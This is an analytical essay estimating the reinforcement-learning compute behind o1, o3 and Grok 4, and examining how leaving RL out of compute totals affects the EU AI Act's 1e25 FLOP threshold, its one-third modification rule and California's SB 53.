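Serial time limits the number of rounds but only weakly constrains FLOP, since rollouts within a round can run in parallel. A run with R1-Zero's model size, mean rollout length and 8,192 rollouts per round would use 2.3e23 FLOP over 12,000 rounds. With 100 times as many rollouts per round, it would use 2.3e25 FLOP in the same 90 days. Serial time limits compute only once extra rollouts stop improving each update, and nobody outside OpenAI or xAI knows where that point was for o3 or Grok 4.

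An asynchronous system loosens the time constraint further. If the developer accepts rollouts that began up to four updates earlier, it can make four updates while one long rollout is being generated, so the time needed for 12,000 rounds allows about 48,000 updates. Stale rollouts limit how far the developer can take this, but a leading company with a good asynchronous system probably ran short of GPUs or suitable problems before it ran out of time.

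### From R1 to o1 to o3

Epoch AI's reasoning in May 2025 was that R1's RL had taken about 6e23 FLOP, that R1 and o1 had very similar benchmark scores, and that o3 had ten times the RL compute of o1. Together these imply about 6e23 FLOP of RL compute for o1 and 6e24 for o3. Epoch AI gave no figure for either OpenAI model, and thought only that R1 could reasonably set a baseline.

Using DeepSeek's published settings lowers the R1-Zero estimate to about 1.3e22, which also lowers the estimates based on it. If o1 used as much RL compute as R1-Zero, o3 used about 1.3e23.

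That assumes o1 has as many active parameters as R1, although its higher running costs suggest that it is larger. Those costs also depend on the hardware and software, so we can't tell from them whether o1 is three or ten times as large.

One could also estimate o1's RL compute from R1-Zero's ratio of RL to pretraining compute instead of its absolute amount of RL compute. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that GPT-4o's training took 3.8e25 FLOP, about 11.5 times V3's. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used the same ratio as DeepSeek, 0.4 percent, the RL took 1.5e23 FLOP. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1 and o3.

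| What o1 is assumed to share with R1-Zero | o1's RL compute | o3's, at ten times |
|---|---|---|
| The total in Epoch's original estimate | 6e23 | 6e24 |
| Tokens and model size | 1.3e22 | 1.3e23 |
| Tokens, with three times the active parameters | 3.9e22 | 3.9e23 |
| Tokens, with ten times the active parameters | 1.3e23 | 1.3e24 |
| Ratio of RL to pretraining FLOP | 1.5e23 | 1.5e24 |

The last four rows use DeepSeek's published settings and a mean length of 8,000 tokens. They differ by a factor of 12, not counting any uncertainty in the number of tokens.

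### Why equal scores don't fix o1's compute

OpenAI could have reached R1's scores with less RL than DeepSeek used, so R1's RL compute isn't a lower bound for o1's. OpenAI may have started from a better base model or chosen problems of more suitable difficulty. Epoch points out that OpenAI pioneered reasoning models and had reportedly worked on them since 2023, which could have made its training more efficient than DeepSeek's.

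R1's RL compute isn't an upper bound on o1's either. DeepSeek had less access to compute than OpenAI, and Epoch suggests that this may have pushed it to train more efficiently. OpenAI also had to discover that large-scale RL worked, whereas DeepSeek knew it from the announcement of o1. And OpenAI may have trained o1 on subjects that AIME doesn't measure.

Equal scores would imply equal RL compute only if OpenAI and DeepSeek were on the same curve of score against RL compute. To reach any given score, OpenAI could need 10 or 100 times as much RL compute as DeepSeek, or only a tenth or a hundredth as much.

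R1 shows that a developer could match o1's AIME score with about 1e22 FLOP of RL, but not that o1's RL took that much.

### How the errors combine

Each step from R1 to o1 adds its own uncertainty, and the uncertainties multiply. The natural way to combine them is on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 10 counts as 1, a factor of 3 as 0.48 and a factor of 2 as 0.30. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

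combined = √(1² + 0.48² + 0.30²) ≈ 1.15, or a factor of 10^1.15 ≈ 14

Multiplying the three factors gives 60, the worst case, in which every error is at its limit and in the same direction.

For o1, the uncertainty could be a factor of 10 for the number of tokens, a factor of 3 for the model's size, and a factor of 2 for R1-Zero's mean length and the details of the count. These factors are judgements. Applied to 3.9e22 FLOP, the estimate for the middle model size in the table, they give a range from about 3e21 to 5.5e23. For o3, OpenAI's "order of magnitude" could mean anything from 5 to 20, which adds another factor of 2. This raises the combined factor only to 15, and the range is 2.5e22 to 6e24. Epoch's original figures, 6e23 for o1 and 6e24 for o3, are at the very top of these ranges.

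Most of the combined error comes from the number of tokens o1 generated in RL. If OpenAI published that number, the combined factor would fall from 14 to under 4, even with the model's size still secret. Removing the factor of 2 altogether would only lower the combined factor to 13.

The same method narrows Epoch's assumption for the o-series. Combining the two low ends and the two high ends gave 1e23 to 1.5e25, but both inputs are unlikely to be extreme at once. If they are independent, the range is about 1.9e23 to 8e24, with a middle of 1.2e24, which is 30 times the 3.9e22 from the R1 anchor. Epoch may have had its own high estimate for R1 in mind when it chose 1 to 30 percent, which would explain part of the gap. But OpenAI also had far more compute than DeepSeek, so the higher figure can't be dismissed.

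Treating the errors in model size and token count as independent is a strong assumption. A company with plenty of compute is likely to train a larger model and also generate more tokens, so the errors probably go together. If they always went together, they would multiply to 30, and the combined factor for o1 would be 32 instead of 14. This mostly raises the top of the range, because there are reasons to think OpenAI trained a larger model and generated more tokens than DeepSeek, and few to think the opposite. Denain and Wu handle a similar problem by drawing one utilization figure and one price for all models in each round of their simulation, so that a shared error doesn't average out.

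For comparison, Epoch's database has three grades of confidence, with 90 percent intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. The widest grade, "Speculative", is for estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for undisclosed inputs, and would suit o1. Even that interval would have been too narrow for Epoch's estimate for R1-Zero, which was too high by a factor of 48 because of one misread batch size.

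### Grok 4 and Epoch's total

Epoch AI has published estimates of total training compute for xAI's models, but not of their RL compute alone. It puts Grok 2 at 3.0e25 FLOP, Grok 3 at 4.6e26 and Grok 4 at about 5e26, and calls Grok 4 the largest known training run. It also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It warns of significant uncertainty, because it worked from what it knew about Grok 3, an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up, and often vague public statements.

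The two totals give only a rough estimate of Grok 4's RL compute. If Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3, as xAI's launch slide showed, subtracting Grok 3's 4.6e26 FLOP from Grok 4's 5e26 leaves 4e25 for RL. That is 9 percent of pretraining, which seems inconsistent with xAI's claim of RL "at pretraining scale". But a total that rounds to 5e26 could be anything from 4.5e26 to 5.5e26, which leaves between nothing and 9e25 FLOP for RL.

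Epoch's Grok 3 figure of 4.6e26 may also be too high as an estimate of pretraining. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes Musk as saying that Grok 3's pretraining used ten times more compute than Grok 2, which would be 3.0e26 based on Epoch's figure for Grok 2. Epoch's Grok 3 figure is about 15 times its Grok 2 figure. Similarly, R&D World reports that Musk thought Colossus might be nearer 15 than ten times as powerful as xAI's previous supercomputer.

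Both pretraining figures can be combined with different readings of "pretraining scale":

| Meaning of "pretraining scale" | Total if pretraining took 3.0e26 | Total if pretraining took 4.6e26 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal FLOP | 6.0e26 | 9.2e26 |
| Equal GPU-hours, RL at a third of the utilization | 4.0e26 | 6.1e26 |
| Equal GPU-hours, RL at a tenth of the utilization | 3.3e26 | 5.1e26 |

RL compute varies fifteenfold across the readings, from 3e25 to 4.6e26, but every total is within a factor of two of Epoch's 5e26. Epoch's figure therefore can't show which reading is right.

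Epoch's GPU-hours are harder to reconcile with the claim. R&D World reports about 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3. If RL used the same number again, Grok 4's total would be about 400 million, well above Epoch's 246 million. Epoch's total exceeds Grok 3's by only 46 million hours, which would occupy 200,000 GPUs for less than ten days. xAI's RL may have matched pretraining in the number of GPUs but not in duration, or Epoch may have assumed too small an increase.

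The figures for GPU-hours and FLOP are also hard to reconcile. To perform 5e26 FLOP in 246 million H100-hours, the GPUs would have to average 56 percent of their 16-bit peak, which is above Epoch's typical range even for pretraining. That is 28 percent of the 8-bit peak, which is more reasonable but still high if a large part of those hours went to RL.

The hardware ceiling doesn't rule out equal FLOP, since 200,000 GPUs could perform 4.7e26 FLOP in 90 days at 30 percent utilization. But equal FLOP is unlikely because Colossus had been at full size for at most 70 days. Matching 3.0e26 FLOP in that time would take 25 percent utilization, and matching 4.6e26 would take 38 percent. Both are above Denain and Wu's ranges for RL. xAI could have made up some of the difference by starting earlier or by generating in 8-bit.

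A middle estimate can start from the cluster. If xAI used between half and all of Colossus for 40 to 70 days at 10 percent utilization, the RL would have taken 3.5e25 to 1.2e26 FLOP, with a middle of about 6e25. At R1-Zero's utilization, the middle would be 2e25. A floor of 4e24 assumes that xAI used the whole cluster for only a week at 3.5 percent utilization.

### The resulting ranges

Another judgement by Epoch can lower the ceilings for OpenAI's models below the hardware limit. Epoch's article on GPT-5 lists o3 among the leading models that used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch estimates GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP, so o3's total would be below 6.3e25. If o3's base model took 1e25, the low end for GPT-4o, at most about 5e25 remains for RL. With Epoch's central figure for GPT-4o, only 2.5e25 remains. o1 had between a twentieth and a fifth of o3's RL compute, so its ceiling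 is a fifth of 5e25, or 1e25.

| Model | Floor in FLOP | Central value | Ceiling in FLOP | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 3e21 | None; 4e22 from R1, 1e24 from Epoch's assumed share | 1e25 | OpenAI generated about as many RL tokens as DeepSeek, within a factor of ten |
| o3 | 3e22 | None; 4e23 from R1 | 5e25 | The same assumption, and a tenfold increase that refers only to RL |
| Grok 4 | 4e24 | 6e25 | 5e26 | The length of the RL run and its utilization |

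A company can't use more compute than its hardware can supply, but the ceilings for o1 and o3 are below that limit and depend on Epoch's view of o3's total compute. The floors could be too high if OpenAI's training was far more efficient than DeepSeek's. For o1, the upper half of the range seems more likely because OpenAI has large resources and published budgets are biased low.

Grok 4 has the narrowest range, though xAI published no recipe for it. The cluster size and the claim about scale constrain the estimate more than R1's detailed settings do, because they concern Grok 4 itself. If Grok 4's central value and Jimmy Ba's claim that it used ten times any rival's RL compute were both right, o3 would have used at most 6e24 FLOP. Epoch's original reasoning implies the same figure, but Ba's claim is too weak to confirm it.

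### Closed models released in 2026

No public range seems to exist for the RL compute of a leading closed model released in 2026. Cursor's percentages for Composer 2 and 2.5 come closest, but they cover continued pretraining as well as RL. Epoch's summary of its main findings from 2026 still lists Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known training run. OpenAI has called GPT-6 Astra's run its largest but hasn't given the total compute.

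An outsider can still calculate a hardware ceiling. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million, and that research and development used about half of its compute that year. If OpenAI devoted half of that research capacity to one RL run for 90 days, at 10 percent utilization, the run would use 3.4e26 FLOP. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and the same assumptions give 2.3e26. Both figures use end-of-2025 fleets, but OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, so its ceiling for a run late in 2026 could be several times higher.

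## Compute totals and legal thresholds when reinforcement learning is left out

A total that covers only pretraining is too low by an amount that depends on the RL-to-pretraining ratio:

total = pretraining × (1 + ratio)

share missed = ratio / (1 + ratio)

Take an invented model with 8e24 FLOP of pretraining:

| RL-to-pretraining ratio in FLOP | Total in FLOP | Share missed by counting only pretraining |
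|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.4e24 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.2e25 | 33% |
| 2 | 2.4e25 | 67% |

The first error is smaller than the usual uncertainty in a compute estimate, but the last leaves out most of the training compute. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, and this model crosses that threshold at a ratio of 0.25.

The ratio has to be in FLOP. A ratio of 0.5 measured in GPU-hours would be only about 0.02 in FLOP if the RL ran as inefficiently as it did for Olmo 3 32B Think. The total would then be 8.2e24 FLOP, safely below the legal threshold.

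### What Epoch AI counts

Many comparisons of AI models rely on Epoch AI's estimates. Its September 2025 analysis of GPT-5 defines training compute as the compute for a model's final training run, including RL and other post-training but excluding experiments. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, about 5e26 FLOP, is a single total, so the RL compute can't be determined from it.

How to count distillation and synthetic data is less settled. Epoch leaves open whether the total for a small model should include the training compute of a larger model that wrote its data. If it should, the total for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus would include OpenAI's compute for o3-mini and could be orders of magnitude higher.

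### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch concluded in the same analysis that OpenAI had very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT model had used more than the one before it. OpenAI hadn't published either total, so Epoch based its conclusion on costs and on what OpenAI had time to do.

The cost argument is that RL for reasoning had let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's example, a model that needs $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training under the old methods would need only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training under the new ones. The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data and varies by benchmark.

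This explains why OpenAI could have used less compute, but OpenAI could also have put the savings into a much longer RL stage or run the new RL on GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. RL experiments take longer on larger models, good training problems take time to design and collect, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. So Epoch assumes OpenAI scaled RL on a smaller model as far as it could before the August release, and that this wasn't enough to close the compute gap.

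The amount of RL needed to overturn the conclusion depends on GPT-5's pretraining compute. The table uses Epoch's illustrative assumption that GPT-4.5's post-training compute was 1 percent of its pretraining compute.

| GPT-5's pretraining as a share of GPT-4.5's | GPT-5's RL-to-pretraining ratio at which the totals are equal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 |
| 25% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 |

An RL-to-pretraining compute ratio of 9 in FLOP is hard to believe for a general-purpose model in August 2025, especially since RL's lower utilization would make the ratio in GPU-hours even higher. A ratio of 1 is more plausible, because xAI had claimed RL "at pretraining scale" for Grok 4 a month earlier. The conclusion is therefore fairly safe if GPT-5 used several times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, but doubtful if it used half as much.

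Some accounts, such as Transformer's, report Epoch's claim more narrowly, saying that GPT-5 used less *pretraining* compute than its predecessor. The amount of RL compute doesn't affect whether that version is true, but Epoch's own claim covers the whole final training run. Epoch also thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's yearly research and development spending on compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

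Epoch doesn't seem to have revised the comparison since. It predicted that "GPT-6" would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra's training run as its largest yet. If OpenAI measured size in FLOP, the prediction was right, but that doesn't help estimate GPT-5's RL compute, which is still unknown.

### The projected meeting point

In May 2025, Epoch AI wrote that RL compute would probably catch up with the largest training runs "by 2026" if it started from R1's level and kept growing as fast as it had between o1 and o3.

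The date follows from the size of the gap and the two growth rates. A fourfold increase each year, the pace of total training compute, is about 0.05 orders of magnitude a month. A tenfold increase every four months, the pace of RL, is 0.25, so

months until they meet = gap in orders of magnitude / (0.25 − 0.05)

Epoch estimated R1's RL compute at 6e23 FLOP and that of the largest runs at more than 1e26. This gap of 2.2 orders of magnitude would close in 11 months, around the end of 2025. DeepSeek's later figures lower R1-Zero's RL compute to about 1.3e22 FLOP, which widens the gap to 3.9 orders of magnitude. At the same growth rate, it would close in 19 months, in August 2026. If tenfold growth took five months instead of four, it would take 26 months. Epoch's projection was more sensitive to its starting figure than it looked. Starting from o3, which probably had more RL than R1, would bring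 the date forward again.

Four months later, Epoch AI still thought RL was growing much faster than pretraining and couldn't keep up that pace for much more than a year. The evidence since then is mixed. xAI's claim for Grok 4 could mean that RL had caught up with pretraining by July 2025, if the company meant FLOP. Cursor attributes 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute to training after the base model. The shares are lower among open developers. DeepSeek reported that V3.2's post-training cost just over 10 percent as much as its pretraining, and RL took 17 percent of all the GPU-hours used to develop Olmo 3.

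A high ratio doesn't show that a model's RL compute has reached the scale of the largest training runs. Even on the highest reading, Composer's later training took 3.3e25 FLOP, about a fifteenth of Epoch's total for Grok 4. Epoch was right that RL compute would soon stop being negligible. But OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic haven't published enough to determine whether it has reached the scale of the largest runs and whether its growth has slowed as a result.

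### What counts under the AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider, usually its developer, must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, which the European Commission explains in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

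The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives these examples:

| Use of compute | Counts toward 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters at any stage | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer starts from or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not required |
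| Training a parent model used for distillation | Not required |
| Training reward models and value functions | Not required |
| Evaluations, and experiments whose only product is a lesson for the researchers | Not required |

The annex doesn't mention RL, but the general rule clearly covers it. RL updates change the parameters, and rollouts are in effect private synthetic data, so the compute for both, which together make up the usual coefficient of 8, should count. Discarded rollouts should count too. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

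PPO's critic is a value function, so a developer can leave out its training. If all of the helper models are as large as the trained model, this lowers PPO's coefficient from 20 to 14. The exemption covers only the training of a reward model, so running one to score rollouts probably counts under the general rule. In Labiad and colleagues' system, a frozen model used nearly all of the compute, so most of the total would depend on whether running that model counts.

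The distillation exemption matters more. A company could use a lot of compute on RL for a teacher model, then train a student on the teacher's answers. The student's total would include the compute for generating those answers if they stayed private, but not the compute for the teacher's RL. DeepSeek could apparently leave R1-Zero's entire RL run out of R1's total for this reason, though that run used less than 1 percent as much compute as V3's pretraining. With a larger teacher, the legal total could omit most of the compute that produced the student's abilities.

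The exemption is still understandable. A teacher model may belong to another company that keeps its compute secret, and one teacher can be used to train dozens of students. Counting the teacher's full training compute each time would add the same FLOP to every student's total.

### Estimating the legal total

Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. A provider that reports only pretraining compute will exceed that margin once RL compute exceeds 30 percent of pretraining compute, even if the pretraining figure is exact.

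The European Commission describes two methods for estimating training compute, one based on the model's architecture and one that multiplies GPU time by peak speed and utilization. The second is risky for RL if it uses the 50 percent utilization from the Commission's worked examples. For R1-Zero's run, it would give 1.8e23 FLOP, about 14 times the estimate based on tokens. This is mainly a risk for outsiders, since providers can measure their own utilization.

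The Commission expects providers to estimate the cumulative total before a large pretraining run begins and to keep track of it afterwards. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Development after release is part of the same model's lifecycle, so another round of RL could push a model past the threshold months after customers started using it. The hypothetical model with a ratio of 0.05 would need only 1.6e24 FLOP of further training to cross it.

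According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that its capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The compute total therefore mostly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case.

### The one-third rule

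A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of the result, with legal duties of its own. Under the Commission's indicative test, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, or equivalently more than a quarter of the two combined.

Suppose a company takes another company's base model, pretrained with 6e24 FLOP, and uses another 9e24 on RL. That is more than four times the 2e24 the test requires. Because the company started from the base model's weights, it also counts the base model's compute, which brings the cumulative total to 1.5e25. The new model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk, although neither company used 1e25 on its own.

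Cursor's Composer 2.5 is close to this example. Kimi K2.5's pretraining took about 5.9e24 FLOP, so the limit is about 2.0e24. Cursor's later training took between 3.3e24 and 3.3e25 FLOP, depending on how the 85 percent is read, and exceeds the limit on every reading. Adding Kimi's pretraining brings the total to between 9.2e24 and 3.9e25, and the lowest figure is just under 1e25. Whether the Act presumes a systemic risk could therefore depend on whether Cursor's chart caption refers to FLOP or GPU-hours. These are outside calculations, and the Commission would have access to better numbers.

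For models that don't pose a systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". This definition arguably excludes generating rollouts, which would lower the RL coefficient from 8 to 6. Composer 2.5 would still exceed the limit, at 2.5e24 FLOP on the lowest reading.

If a company doesn't know the base model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of a legal threshold. For a base model that already counts as a systemic risk, the limit is 3.3e24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 1e23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. That is 3.3e22 FLOP, about a sixtieth of the limit for Kimi, and an RL run on the scale of MiniMax-M1's could exceed it.

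In July 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would meet the one-third criterion and called it "primarily forward-looking". Cursor released Composer 2.5 ten months later. The rule still has little effect on most companies that adapt models, because they use relatively little compute to do so.

### Changes in 2026, and California's threshold

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change this part. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the amending regulation, which has been in force since 27 July and mainly delays the rules for high-risk AI systems. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026.

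The 1e25 threshold has been under discussion for longer. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among those priorities. In April 2026, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. There is no sign that the Commission has changed the figure since.

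A higher threshold would cover fewer models, but omitting RL could still change the answer for models whose pretraining compute falls just below the new threshold. If the threshold were 1e26 FLOP, a model with 8e25 FLOP of pretraining would reach it if its RL compute were 25% of its pretraining compute.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already sets its threshold for a frontier model at 1e26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by reporting only pretraining. On Epoch's figures, Grok 4 is above 1e26 with or without its RL. A model with 6e25 FLOP of pretraining would cross the threshold if its RL compute were about 0.67 times its pretraining compute.

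### Pretraining as a proxy

Some people would still use pretraining compute, for decent reasons. The six-FLOP rule needs only a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, which many open developers publish, and it works the same way for a model from 2020 as for one from 2026. It also avoids disputes over rollouts, reward models and what "later training" includes. The European Commission likewise chose training compute as a criterion partly because it combines model size and training data in one number that is fairly easy to estimate.

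Pretraining compute also still predicts performance to some extent. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so it is reasonable to assume that methods changed little between them. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scored at or above the level this trend implied. It may have gained a reputation as a disappointment more because cheaper alternatives were available than because pretraining had stopped helping.

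Those alternatives are the main problem with the proxy. R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold during RL with no change in pretraining. The models with the most compute are also often not the best. Epoch AI notes that the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, yet most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat its rivals.

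Leaving out RL also distorts comparisons across years. If RL added 1 percent to a typical model's pretraining compute in 2023 and 100 percent in 2026, pretraining alone would understate the growth factor in total training compute by about half. It would cover nearly all of the training compute in 2023 but only half in 2026.

Adding RL to the total doesn't fully fix this. A sum treats one FLOP of RL as equal to one FLOP of pretraining, but by Epoch's rough figures, a small amount of RL can replace a great deal of pretraining. Two models with the same total can therefore differ widely in ability. Pretraining compute is still a good way to compare base models, but for a reasoning model it is a lower bound on training compute, and people who publish it should label it as one.

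### Reporting each stage separately

Morrison and colleagues recommend that developers report the resources used at every stage, including post-training and data generation. They also ask for the resources used in development, even if only as a multiple of those used in the final run. Readers could use the same breakdown to answer many of the questions about compute.

With separate figures, readers could add up whichever stages their purpose requires. Olmo 3's final runs, for example, took 1.5 million H100-hours and its development another 6.8 million, not counting data generation. Someone studying energy use would want to include all three. Under the EU's rules, a developer can leave out most of the development compute. It can also leave out the compute used to generate data if the data is publicly accessible, as the institute's generally is, but a company that kept the same data private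 would have to count that compute.

The most useful breakdown for RL would include the FLOP and GPU-hours of the final run, and whether those figures cover generation, scoring and discarded rollouts. It would also list continued pretraining separately, which would have resolved most of the uncertainty about Composer. The work is feasible, since a nonprofit did it for a family of models with several post-training stages.

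Regulators may get some of this information before the public does. Under the AI Act, providers must document the computing resources used in training and give the AI Office that documentation on request. The notification for a model above 1e25 FLOP must include the estimated compute to two significant figures and the estimation method. Providers don't have to publish the documentation or the notification, and the notification doesn't have to separate RL compute from pretraining compute.

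Companies have commercial reasons to keep exact compute budgets secret, but disclosing a rough ratio would reveal much less. If the developer of the hypothetical 8e24 FLOP model disclosed only that RL used 10 to 20 percent as much compute as pretraining, outsiders could calculate that the two stages together used at most 9.6e24 FLOP.
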